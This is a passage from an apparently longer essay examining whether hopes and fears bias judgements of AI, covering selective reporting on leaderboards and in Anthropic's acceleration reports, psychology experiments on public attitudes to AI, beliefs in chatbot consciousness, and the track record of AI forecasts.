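Few people would follow that rule deliberately. A more common version is to stop looking for errors once the result seems right. If the agent scores 40%, Mira suspects a bug, looks for one and may well find it. If it scores 80%, she starts writing the paper. Over time she fixes the bugs that lower her agent's score and leaves in the ones that raise it. Tomas, who expects the agent to score 40%, would do the opposite. Both would be right to check surprising results, but they would introduce bias by checking unsurprising ones less carefully.

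### The results that nobody prints

McGreivy and Hakim also found evidence that researchers tend to leave out unfavourable speed comparisons. One kind of neural network for solving fluid equations is well known to be slower than conventional software. In a random sample of 60 papers on this method, only seven compared its speed with that of a conventional method anywhere in the text. By contrast, of the 76 papers that claimed to outperform a conventional method on similar equations, 61 put the comparison in the abstract.

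In a wider sample, 232 abstracts mentioned good or bad experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only good ones, 12 mentioned both, and none mentioned only bad ones. McGreivy and Hakim call this evidence of biased reporting, but not proof. They accept that other factors may contribute, though they aren't sure which. One possibility is that researchers abandon unpromising ideas before they have anything to publish.

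Companies have more to gain from leaving results out. On the website Chatbot Arena, people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer, and the votes produce a public ranking. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a few large companies could test many versions of a model privately and reveal only the one they liked. By the researchers' count, Meta tested 27 versions privately before releasing its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good, the top scorer would land about two standard deviations above the average by luck alone. To show that luck matters, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069.

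The site's operators replied that any developer could ask for private tests, and that the public score comes from new votes on the version a company releases. New votes do remove the part of the lead that came from luck, as new delivery problems would for Mira. The operators also argued that a company makes a better product by trying several versions and releasing the one people prefer. That is true, but the ranking then partly measures how many versions each company could try.

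The site operators' defence was also weaker in practice than in theory. A few weeks before Singh and colleagues published, Meta had reached second place with a version of Llama 4 that it had adapted for conversation. The version it released to the public came 32nd when the operators tested it. The operators changed their rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* had several authors who worked for Cohere, a smaller company whose models compete on the same site, and the site's operators depend on the cooperation of the large companies. Each side could question the other's motives, but the number of private versions and what happened to Llama 4 are documented.

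### Failures that outlive the models

Sceptics also report results selectively. Samuel Bowman, then at New York University, called this underclaiming in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2022). He argued that language researchers, often in reaction to hype, played down their field's successes when describing its results, and that this had led to false statements about what the best systems could not do.

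One of his examples was a 2017 experiment by Robin Jia and Percy Liang. They added a distracting sentence to passages in a reading test, and the average score of 16 programs fell from 75% to 36%. The experiment was sound, but other researchers kept citing it as evidence about language technology in general after those programs had fallen out of use and newer models had become much harder to distract.

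Bowman thought that most of these researchers meant well, but he worried that exaggerating AI's failures would make their warnings about its harms less credible. He later joined Anthropic, which benefits when people think highly of language models. Readers can still check his complaint easily, because cited papers normally list which models were tested and when.

In the late 1950s the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built the perceptron, an early neural network. As Mitchell recounts, the *New York Times* reported in 1958 that the US Navy expected it to walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. In their 1969 book *Perceptrons*, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved mathematically that simple networks of this kind could not do certain tasks. This is the most famous sceptical result in AI, and one of the two men later discussed his motives.

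The best-known example of a task that a simple perceptron can't do is detecting when exactly one of two inputs is on. The perceptron multiplies each input (1 for on, 0 for off) by its weight, w₁ or w₂, and outputs "yes" if the total is above a threshold t. With both inputs off, the total is 0 and the output should be "no", so t can't be below 0. With only one on, the output should be "yes", so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. But then w₁ + w₂ is greater than 2t, which is at least t, so the perceptron wrongly outputs "yes" when both are on.

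Adding another layer of units solves the problem. Minsky and Papert knew that networks could have more layers, but their "intuitive judgement" was that extending their study to such networks would be "sterile", and they left it to others to confirm or reject this. Researchers later found good ways to train networks with many layers, including today's language models.

In a 1988 essay, *One AI or Many?*, Papert wrote that "there was some hostility in the energy behind the research reported in *Perceptrons*". He said that part of the drive came from seeing money and effort go to neural networks, which he considered misguided, but that most of it came from deeper scientific concerns. He was recalling events from about twenty years earlier, and he still thought people were exaggerating the power of the newer networks.

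Hostility doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, and anyone can check the one above. It could have influenced which limits Minsky and Papert chose to study and how pessimistic they were about networks they had not studied, though Papert doesn't say in his essay that it did.

### A company that left out its doubts

Anthropic's reports on how much AI speeds up the company's own research don't neatly fit the expectation, which most people would have, that an AI company will exaggerate when it assesses its own models. Such a company controls every step of the assessment, from naming to reporting.

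Anthropic publishes reports on risks, including the danger that AI will take over AI research. In its February report, the company rated the risk of catastrophe from such automation "very low". METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, reviewed the report in May. It agreed with the conclusion but thought the report's evidence was inadequate to establish it. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

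The public version of Anthropic's August report described a large speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

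According to METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed low catastrophic risk but had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, and too small for any measurement of this kind to detect. But Anthropic left its own doubt out of the public version, which mattered because readers would have thought the company was confident of being on the safe side of the line.

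METR's own estimate for October also depends heavily on how it analysed the data. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. In the part of the analysis that used benchmark scores, different assumptions about task difficulty gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times. METR was also estimating a slightly different quantity from the one in the August report, since some of the extra speed came from causes other than AI.

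Other Anthropic figures look too high. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* questioned a staff survey that suggested a fourfold gain from one model, and asked exactly how the question was worded and how long people spent answering it. In informal polls in October, Anthropic's staff said on average that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Someone who writes code 12 times faster can still spend most of the week waiting for an experiment to finish, so their overall output may rise by much less.

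Anthropic has a commercial reason to make its models sound powerful, and a reason to report a number that falls below a threshold in its safety policy. The published documents don't show that either reason affected what it wrote. In September its chief executive, Dario Amodei, named the acceleration as his first concern, which suggests the company wasn't trying to hide it.

Some outsiders had expected a smaller speed-up than METR found. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. They had less information than the company, which is enough to explain their lower expectations.

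Readers still can't check most of the evidence. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted a majority of what the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

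## What do experiments show about the public's judgements of AI?

Most people judge AI without testing it carefully. They see a statistic in the news, try a chatbot, or hear that a machine wrote the poem they have just read. Psychologists can control these experiences in an experiment, but they seldom control what people want, so many results that look like wishful thinking could also come from what people already believed.

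### Clerks against machines

*Motivated reasoning about artificial intelligence in public policy* (Hemesath and Tepe, 2025) tested whether Germans could read a simple table correctly when it went against their view of AI. In the first study, 1,692 people read about a fictitious survey of residents who had applied for parking permits. Clerks had processed some of the applications and an AI system the rest.

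| Who processed the application | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Share satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 348 | 98 | 78% |
| AI | 202 | 41 | 83% |

Participants saw the counts but not the last column, and had to say which got the better rating. The correct answer is AI, but the largest number in the table belongs to the clerks, which can mislead people in the same way as Kahan's skin cream table. Other participants saw the numbers swapped, so that the clerks did better.

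About half of the participants were a control group, who saw the same numbers for "Municipality A" and "Municipality B". Everyone had already filled in a questionnaire about their attitudes to AI, and in the control group those attitudes made no difference. People who saw the real labels were about 20 percentage points more likely than the control group to answer correctly if the right answer strongly suited their attitude to AI, and more than 20 points less likely if it strongly clashed. The main analysis pools enthusiasts and sceptics, so it doesn't show which side was more biased.

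A second study, with 2,464 people, covered the safety of self-driving cars and predictions of whether prisoners would reoffend. The results for cars were similar. In the prisoner case, which used the same numbers as the parking permits, people did worse when the right answer clashed with their attitude but no better when the two agreed.

Hemesath and Tepe also asked whether the government should regulate AI more strictly. People's views on this made almost no difference in the parking permit case and only a slight difference in the car case. In the prisoner case, people whose view of regulation clashed with the right answer were up to 15 percentage points less likely to give it. The measure of these views was rough because it relied on a single question.

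Only 52% of answers about parking permits were correct, barely better than a coin flip, so many people can't have been working out the proportions. Suppose that out of every 100 people, 30 calculate the right answer, 26 wrongly go by the larger number and 44 guess. With neutral labels, half of the guessers are right, which makes 52 correct answers. With the real labels, all the guessers might go by their opinion of AI. Then 74 people would be right when that opinion matches the correct answer and 30 when it doesn't, a swing of 22 points each way. These numbers are made up, but they reproduce the real result without assuming that anyone who understood the table misread it.

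Guessing from an opinion of AI isn't necessarily wishful thinking, either. The questionnaire covers feelings such as excitement and discomfort, but also whether AI is useful and whether it makes errors. People who think AI makes a lot of errors would guess that the clerks did better, even if they wished otherwise. Hemesath and Tepe measured these attitudes rather than assigning them, so they have good evidence that people's existing views affect how they read figures about AI, but not that those views are wishes.

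### Smarter than a chimpanzee

In *Unaware or Unaccepting*, Meikle (2018) tried to vary how unwelcome a conclusion about AI was. In one experiment, 802 Americans compared the intelligence of computers with that of either humans or chimpanzees, then chose how fast computers improve each year. Meikle then told them what their answers implied. For example, someone who said that humans are 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improve by 50% a year was told that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans in 50 years.

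On a scale from 1 to 7, people's average agreement with this kind of conclusion was 4.29 when it was about humans and 4.54 when it was about chimpanzees. Meikle thinks this is because people don't want computers to surpass them, but don't mind computers surpassing chimpanzees. The gap is small, at about a sixth of a standard deviation, and wishful thinking isn't the only possible explanation. Participants may have thought that computers already outdo chimpanzees at most things. Or, as Meikle acknowledges, they may have thought that human and computer intelligence don't belong on one scale.

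Participants also had good reason to reject what their answers implied. They could choose only annual growth rates of 1%, 25%, 50%, 100% or 250%, so someone who thought the true figure was 10% had to pick something else. Over 50 years, computers become about 117 times more intelligent at 10% a year and about 70,000 times more intelligent at 25%. This problem affected both groups, so it doesn't explain the gap between them, but it makes rejecting the implied result look less irrational.

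The gap was wider (4.31 against 4.89) among the 318 people who chose a growth rate of 50% or more. But they chose the rate after answering the question about humans or chimpanzees, and that question may have influenced who ended up in this subgroup.

In another experiment, 639 people rated four statements about the future. Some saw a neutral version, while others saw the same statements with a good or a bad ending.

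| Neutral statement | Good ending | Bad ending |
|---|---|---|
| By 2060, machines can do most tasks that humans can do today | People are free to pursue their passions | Mass unemployment |
| By 2040, all cars on the road drive themselves | People can sleep, eat or watch films in them | People may no longer drive |
| By 2080, computers are far more capable than humans in every way | Computers solve problems such as world hunger | Computers govern humans |
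| By 2080, robots have meaningful relationships with humans | Robots keep lonely people company | Robots replace human friends to some degree |

Average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral statements, 4.15 for those with good endings and 3.66 for those with bad endings. Taken at face value, these averages suggest that dread made people less willing to believe the statements and that hope made no difference. That would fit the experiments by Engelmann and colleagues, in which people showed a wishful bias when they feared a loss but not when they hoped for a gain.

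However, the wording could explain much of this. Each ending adds a claim, and two claims together can't be more probable than either one alone. Someone might give machines a 60% chance of being able to do most tasks by 2060, and a 75% chance of causing mass unemployment if they can. That person should then give the full statement a 45% chance, whatever they hope for.

The good endings also add claims, but they didn't reduce agreement. Hope may have offset the effect of the added claims, or the good endings may be easier to believe than the bad ones. For example, anyone in a self-driving car can watch a film, but a very capable computer can govern people only if it somehow gets the power to. Meikle could have distinguished between these explanations by having people imagine a good or a bad ending and then rate the same neutral statement.

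The wording is a bigger problem in Meikle's last experiment, which had 909 participants. Agreement averaged 4.09 for the prediction that computers would "help humans complete" essentially all jobs and bring prosperity, and 3.48 for the prediction that they would "replace humans in" those jobs and bring poverty. A machine can help with a job that it can't do alone, so the unwelcome prediction also implies that computers are much more capable.

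Meikle also varied how fast the number of affected jobs grew. People agreed more with the slow version than with the fast one (3.99 against 3.63), and he counts this as support for his prediction that people resist the consequences of rapid growth. But the slow version put the outcome in the year 4516 and the fast one in 2055, so the extra 2,461 years could also explain why people agreed with it more.

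University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* describes two experiments that Meikle published with Bryan Bonner in 2024. Meikle and Bonner also concluded that people reject unpleasant implications of growth rates they had predicted themselves. "We're motivated to believe things we want to have happen," Meikle said. The experiments in his dissertation are weak evidence for this, though it may well be true.

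### Is the public behind the experts?

Meikle also argues that the public underestimates AI in general. In September 2017, he asked 213 people when computers would be able to do various tasks, or whether they already could. For four tasks that he counted as already done, the median answers were between 2020 and 2030. The median for beating a professional at poker was 2020, although the program Libratus had beaten four professionals earlier in 2017. Exponential growth bias may have played a part, but many people had probably missed the news. Wishful thinking is an unlikely explanation for the poker answers, since few people probably cared whether a computer could win.

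People were more doubtful about creative and social tasks. Thirty per cent said computers would never write music that people couldn't tell from human music, 52% said they would never write a blockbuster screenplay, and 73% said they would never found a religion. People might want to keep these activities for humans, but they might also sincerely think a machine can't do them.

Contrary to Meikle's prediction, the public gave earlier dates than experts. He asked 388 people when machines would be able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, or when a computer would pass for human in an hour-long typed conversation, a form of the Turing test. For a 50% chance, the public's median answers were 2040 for the professions and 2030 for the Turing test, compared with 2045 and 2040 among experts in earlier surveys. The gap was wider for a 90% chance, with the public giving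 2055 and 2050 and the experts giving 2075 for both.

The experts had answered between 2009 and 2013, so they might have given earlier dates if asked in 2017. But many had been attending conferences on artificial general intelligence, which probably attract people who expect it fairly soon. If the public wanted machines to stay inferior, that wish didn't show in the dates they gave.

Meikle also asked Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell called himself "more pessimistic than most experts" and suggested 2025 or 2030. The median answer from 100 members of the public was 2055. Meikle took this as a sign that the public was behind, but 2025 has passed and people still drive nearly all the miles in the United States.

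### Does fear for a job lower people's opinion of AI?

A translator who fears being replaced has a reason to think that machines translate badly. Meikle cites a 2018 Gallup survey in which most Americans expected AI to eliminate jobs, but not their own. Wishful thinking may explain some of these answers, but if AI eliminates one job in five, four workers in five are right to expect to keep theirs. To find the bias, a researcher would have to compare each person's answer with the risk to their own job.

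Esade's *The invisible shift* describes research by Waytz and colleagues in which people who imagined a robot taking their job were more likely to say that immigrant workers should lose their jobs first. This finding is about who people thought should lose their jobs, rather than whether they thought a robot could do the work. Researchers could test the effect on judgements of capability more directly by telling a random half of a group of translators that their employer will cut jobs if a new system is good enough, and then asking all of them to grade the same translations.

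People may also want to protect their opinion of their own skill. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), 373 people read accounts of events such as car accidents, some of them partly made up, along with verdicts from a fictitious AI lie detector. The detector was right 89% of the time for some participants and 54% of the time for others.

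People sensibly followed the more accurate lie detector more closely, but they departed further from its verdicts when its confidence was higher, especially when the verdict was that someone was lying. Their changes either did not affect accuracy or reduced it. People's flattering overestimates of their own ability to spot lies partly explained this pattern.

Loconte and colleagues also offer explanations that have nothing to do with AI. People generally assume that others are telling the truth, and calling someone a liar is unpleasant, so someone might hesitate to endorse an accusation even if they thought the detector was good. The confidence levels were also a poor guide, because the researchers had paired them with the accounts at random.

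### What makes us human

The psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that when people discussed AI's victories at the board game Go, they soon turned to what AI still couldn't do. Santoro and Monin wondered whether people were changing their idea of what it means to be human so that humans would still seem special. In 2023, they published five studies of this question, with 5,111 participants in total.

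*In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) describes the main experiment, by Santoro and Monin. They listed ten attributes that people share with AI, such as using logic and language, and ten that they considered distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love. About 800 people read an article about either AI or trees, then rated how essential each attribute was to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctively human attributes as more essential. In a later study, just mentioning progress in AI had the same effect.

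Santoro and Monin called this the "AI effect", a name AI researchers already used for the habit of no longer counting a task as a sign of intelligence once a machine can do it. The laboratory finding is different. Santoro and Monin expected people to downgrade the attributes they share with AI, but people didn't. They considered logic as essential to being human as before.

The results don't clearly show a motive either. Someone who has just read about AI may take "essential to being human" to mean "what separates humans from AI", just as someone who has just read about dogs might think of language. People can make that comparison without feeling threatened. In a summary published by the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Santoro and Monin point out that their participants answered before ChatGPT became widely known, and ask whether people who now use such tools every day still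 feel threatened.

Humanlike machines can also have nearly the opposite effect. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, people who saw a humanlike mind in a machine with social and emotional skills later saw real people as less human and treated them worse. The effect weakened when the machine had abilities no human could have. In that case, people saw a contrast between humans and machines, as they seem to have done in Santoro and Monin's experiments.

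### The same text with a different author

Experimenters can also test people's opinions of AI by changing only the named author of a piece of work. In the 16 experiments reported in *The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, by Berg, Raj and Seamans, 27,491 people rated creative writing that they thought was written by a person or by AI. In one experiment, everyone read a poem by ChatGPT, but some participants thought a poet had written it. According to the University of Michigan's *Lit bots beware*, learning that AI had written the text lowered ratings by an average of 6.2%.

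The researchers assigned the labels at random, so the labels must have caused the difference. This is better evidence of cause than Hemesath and Tepe have, but it doesn't show whether people wanted AI to be bad at writing. They may have expected it to be bad. The lower ratings also went along with a feeling that the text was less authentic, so people may have cared about something other than skill. Readers who like a text less for that reason haven't misjudged what AI can do.

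The economist Martin Abel tested whether people act on these ratings. He gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by either a human or an AI, and asked how much money or work they would give to read the rest. The AI label lowered their ratings, but people spent as long reading and offered as much to continue. This was true even of the 36% who said they valued human writing more. Low ratings may therefore partly express support for human writers, much as people asked "who will win?" seem to cheer for their own team.

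AI models have a similar bias. When researchers asked people and AI models to judge creative work, labelling a work as human-made increased preference for it by 13.7 percentage points among the people and 34.3 points among the models. The models have no jobs to lose, so a judge can mark down AI work without having a personal stake. But the models learned from human writing, which may reflect people's wishes.

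Readers can often guess which text is AI-written, so removing the labels doesn't solve the problem. In *A perceptual bias of AI Logical Argumentation Ability in Writing*, about 90% of the students in the first part correctly identified which of two unlabelled essay extracts came from AI. One wrote "Oops" on realising that they had preferred the AI's text. Students who had just taken a half-hour lesson on logical argument rated the human text 3.78 out of 5, compared with 4.20 among those who hadn't, but the two groups gave the AI text similar ratings. The lesson may have made students judge the human author more harshly, but whole classes either took it or didn't, so other differences between the classes could also explain the gap.

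The paper's main conclusion, that students' ratings followed their opinion of AI's logic, is less secure. In its table of averages, the students who preferred the AI text have a lower opinion of AI's logic (3.46 against 3.76). The body of the paper describes the opposite pattern, so two columns in the table are probably swapped. Even if they are, the study measured opinions without changing them, so it can't show that they caused the ratings.

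### Wanting someone to be there

People can also have reasons to overrate a machine. Of these, psychologists have studied loneliness most. In 2008, Nicholas Epley and colleagues found that lonelier people were more likely to describe gadgets, such as an alarm clock that runs away from its owner, as having minds of their own. This was only a correlation in a small sample, but two experiments made people feel lonely. In one, people whose fake personality report predicted a lonely future expressed more belief in ghosts, angels and God than people whose report predicted lasting relationships. In the other, film clips that made people feel isolated led them to describe pets as more thoughtful and sympathetic.

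These experiments come closer to assigning people a wish than most AI research does, though the studies that used random assignment were about gods and pets, not machines. A chatbot should be more tempting than an alarm clock because it answers, remembers and says that it cares.

In *Digital Companionship* (2025), users of Replika, a companion chatbot app, gave their chatbot an average of 3.53 for personhood, while ChatGPT users gave theirs 2.30. The difference could arise because Replika users want company, or because people who easily see a chatbot as a person are more likely to sign up for one as a friend. Replika's makers also design it to seem like a person, so users could notice this and rate it higher without any wishful thinking.

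*AI and Consciousness* (2026) attributes people's impressions of consciousness mostly to how chatbots behave. A system that converses like a person gives users the feeling that somebody is there, and most of them can't see how it works inside. *Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) examines the opposite influence to Epley's, from seeing a mind in an AI to finding it good company. Either influence would make lonely users' hopes and beliefs match.

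Studies differ on how many people think chatbots are conscious. Peters (2026), in *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, cites two recent surveys in which most participants said ChatGPT was conscious. But in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), 975 people rated 26 things and put ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain level with a rock's.

Part of the conflict comes from differences in the questions asked. One of the surveys Peters cites, by Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming, found that most people allowed "some possibility" that ChatGPT has experiences, which is much weaker than believing that it does. Having experiences is also different from feeling pleasure or pain, so someone could think that ChatGPT is faintly aware of a conversation but feels no pain.

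Peters adds that people who call a chatbot conscious may not believe it. He lists ten attitudes that could explain why someone says so. A company may say it to attract customers. Replika's makers advertise a friend that "cares", while one of their help pages says Replika is not a sentient being. A survey participant may give the answer that seems expected, and a Replika forum member may be showing loyalty to the group. Other users are playing along, as they would with a cartoon character.

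Peters distinguishes biased from unbiased belief in chatbot consciousness by how believers respond to evidence. A newcomer who meets a fluent chatbot and concludes that it is conscious may be reasoning well from what they know. Peters counts the belief as unbiased if they would revise it after learning more about how chatbots work, and as biased if they keep explaining the evidence away because they want comfort or company. He offers no new data, but his distinction suggests an experiment in which researchers make some users feel lonely, as Epley did, then give everyone the same evidence against chatbot consciousness and see who changes their mind.

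Some users have something to lose by changing their minds about AI. Peters cites a study by Guingrich and Graziano in which people who saw their chatbot as more conscious and humanlike also felt more positive about it, and those who felt more positive about it had better relationships with family and friends. People probably feel understood more easily if they think somebody is listening. But the link could also arise because people who enjoy their chatbot come to think more highly of it.

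Sceptics can have an equally personal reason to deny that chatbots have minds. Users sometimes feel guilty after insulting a chatbot, and they would have no reason to if it had no mind. In a similar study of animals in 2012, Brock Bastian and colleagues found that people who expected to eat meat soon afterwards attributed less of a mind to the animal it came from. Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI by telling half of the participants that they will have to delete the chatbot they have been talking to, and then asking everyone whether it was conscious.

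## Do the records of AI forecasts show wishful thinking?

A forecast with a date on it can eventually be checked, unlike a claim that a chatbot is conscious. Researchers have collected AI forecasts going back to the 1950s, and since 2022 they have also run tournaments and panels in which many people answer the same questions. Honest forecasters are often wrong, so a wrong forecast alone isn't evidence of bias. The direction of the errors is better evidence, as is whether people with different stakes make different errors.

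| If forecasts depend on | The record should show |
|---|---|
| Hope for what AI will bring | Dates that are too early, especially among people who expect to benefit |
| Dread of AI | Dates that are too late, especially among people who fear it most |
| Commitment to a field | Experts who expect too much of their own field |
| Selection effects | Groups that disagree because of who joined them |
| Habits that need no wish, such as exponential growth bias | Errors in the same direction, whatever people want |

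### Just in time

Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, looked up people who had publicly predicted that humans would move their minds into computers. She compared the date each of them gave with the year they would turn 70, and the two matched. In 2007 Kevin Kelly of the magazine *Wired* generalised this into the "Maes-Garreau law", under which people expect an exciting technology to arrive just in time to benefit them. If the technology could save them from dying, the wish behind the forecast would be obvious. According to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*, nobody kept Maes's data.

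If wishful thinking leads people to predict that human-level AI will arrive just before they die, a 30-year-old who expects to live to 80 will say it is 50 years away, and a 60-year-old with the same expectation will say 20. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for this pattern in a database of 95 predictions. They could estimate the predictor's lifespan for 55 of them. Of those, only 12 (22%) put AI within five years of the predictor's expected death. If the gaps between the predicted arrival of AI and the predictor's expected death were spread evenly over 60 years, about 17% would fall within that window by chance, so there is little sign that predictions cluster around the predictor's expected death.

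AI Impacts, a research project on AI forecasting, used a later version of the database and found a correlation of −0.017 between people's ages and the number of years they expected to wait for AI. If the strict law held, the correlation would be close to −1. People also didn't reliably predict that AI would arrive within their lifetimes. An early count, which assumed a lifespan of 80 years, found that 31 of 65 predictions had AI arriving before the predictor's death.

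AI Impacts takes this as evidence that wishful thinking doesn't strongly influence AI forecasts. That conclusion is fair if the wish is to be saved from death, but people may want AI soon for other reasons, such as money or the success of their research. Human-level AI also wouldn't directly save anyone's life, whereas moving a mind into a computer might, so Maes could have been right about the predictions she collected.

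### About twenty years away

Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters always put AI 15 to 25 years away. Such a date makes a researcher's work seem important, but the researcher will probably have retired before anyone can say the forecast was wrong. Of the 95 predictions, 34 put AI 16 to 25 years ahead. The 15 predictions that had failed by 2012 showed a similar pattern, although a prediction of AI in a hundred years couldn't have failed by then.

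Their best-known conclusion was that experts' predictions look just like non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, explained that this was a mistake, and both men agreed. They had apparently misread a spreadsheet column that recorded how each prediction was made, not who made it. As a result, they counted some people, including the futurist Ray Kurzweil, as both experts and non-experts. The mistake doesn't affect the 34 predictions, which come from both groups together.

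Armstrong then counted the predictions again, grouping them by the predictors' actual occupations. The table combines his figures with median dates for predictions made since 2000, taken from AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions*.

| Group | Median date for human-level AI | Predicted it 10 to 25 years ahead | Predicted it more than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 2033 | 54% | 8% |
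| Other AI researchers | 2051 | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 2031 | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 2101 | 13% | 50% |

Researchers who worked on AGI had the most to gain from predicting that it would arrive soon but not too soon, and they made such predictions twice as often as other AI researchers. They would also have done so if they sincerely thought that AGI was near.

### Why the people building AGI expected it sooner

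The AGI researchers' median forecast is 18 years earlier than other AI researchers'. Grace (2015), in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?*, offers three explanations. AGI researchers may underestimate how long their own project will take, which Caplin and Leahy's model treats as a form of wishful thinking. They may know something that others don't. Or there may be a selection effect, in which people who already expected AGI soon were more likely to work on it.

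Selection alone can produce a large gap between the forecasts of AGI researchers and those of other AI researchers. Suppose that nine equally well-informed AI researchers think AGI is 10, 15, 20, 30, 40, 50, 60, 80 and 100 years away. The three with the shortest forecasts go to work on AGI, and the others don't because they see little point in it yet. The median forecast is now 15 years among the AGI researchers and 55 among the rest, although nobody has changed their mind.

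The median prediction of all nine researchers is still 40 years, so selection hasn't biased the group as a whole. But people working on AGI probably talk about it more. If each of them publishes three predictions and everyone else publishes one, the median published prediction is 20 years. AI Impacts' *AI Timelines* reports a difference in this direction, with dates from surveys about a decade later than those people volunteer.

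Grace found that all three explanations would produce roughly the pattern in the data. The groups were small, with 13 predictions from AGI researchers, 16 from other AI researchers, and six each from futurists and from others. The colleague who sorted people into these groups probably already knew some of their predictions. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would need to record people's forecasts before they chose a field and again some years later.

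In 2023 Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues, rather than relying on people who volunteer their predictions. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, and the same chance that they could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close, yet they are 69 years apart. This small change in wording made far more difference to forecasts than working on AGI did, and a difference caused by wording could easily be mistaken for the effect of a motive.

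### An olympiad medal and the price of hydrogen

These surveys asked about events that may still be decades away. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, included questions with much nearer dates. Its 169 participants were a mix of experts on threats to humanity and superforecasters, people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives results for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had an answer by 2025.

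| Question | Superforecasters | Experts in the field | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the score AI reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | It happened |
| Chance of the score AI reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | It happened |
| Chance of the score AI reached on QuALITY (questions on long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | It happened |
| Chance of AI gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It happened |
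| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable power, 2024 | $4.50 per kg | $3.50 per kg | $7.50 per kg |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, 2024 | 0.32 million tonnes | 0.60 million tonnes | 0.01 million tonnes |

The olympiad forecast was a little unlucky. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) points out that five of that year's six problems were unusually easy, and AI systems from Google and OpenAI solved only those five, which was just enough for gold. With a more typical set of problems, the medal might have come a year later. The four AI questions also aren't independent, because the same improvement in language models helped on all of them, and most of that improvement came after the tournament ended.

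Wishful thinking could explain why forecasters expected clean energy to get cheaper than it did and AI to progress more slowly than it did. People who worry about threats to humanity may want cheaper clean energy and dread rapid progress in AI. But if dread were an important cause of inaccuracy, the people who feared AI most should have made the least accurate forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their beliefs about long-term risks. This is an imperfect test, because the accuracy scores also include questions on other subjects, such as nuclear weapons.

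Experts expected more progress than superforecasters did in every row of the table, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. Commitment to a field would produce this optimism, and so would selection, since people who expect little from a technology seldom spend their careers on it. The experts' better results on AI are weak evidence that they judged it more objectively, because they may have had the same optimism about a field where it happened to be right.

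A habit of guessing near the average, which involves no wishful thinking, could also explain both errors. Suppose a forecaster knows that five technologies will improve by 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% a year, but can't tell which is which. The most sensible guess is 20% for each. The forecaster will then seem too pessimistic about the fastest technology and too optimistic about the slowest. In the tournament, AI benchmark results were among the fastest to change, and carbon capture hardly changed.

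We could distinguish this habit from wishful thinking by looking at forecasts for a technology that people want and that improves quickly. Solar power is one, and official forecasts of its growth were too low for years. That suggests the habit rather than wishful thinking, although one technology isn't enough to decide between them.

Individual forecasters in the tournament, including the experts, also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Still, hopes for the technology don't affect a rule that extends a trend, so Mira and Tomas can compare their forecasts with it.

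### People who expected AI soon

The tournament's participants had mostly underestimated AI, so perhaps people with much earlier timelines would overestimate it. Around the start of 2025, the organisation AI Digest asked 421 people to forecast how AI would do by the end of the year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analysed the answers with AI Digest and another group. Half of the forecasters expected that by 2030 machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and 90% expected this by 2040. About three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome from this, such as human extinction.

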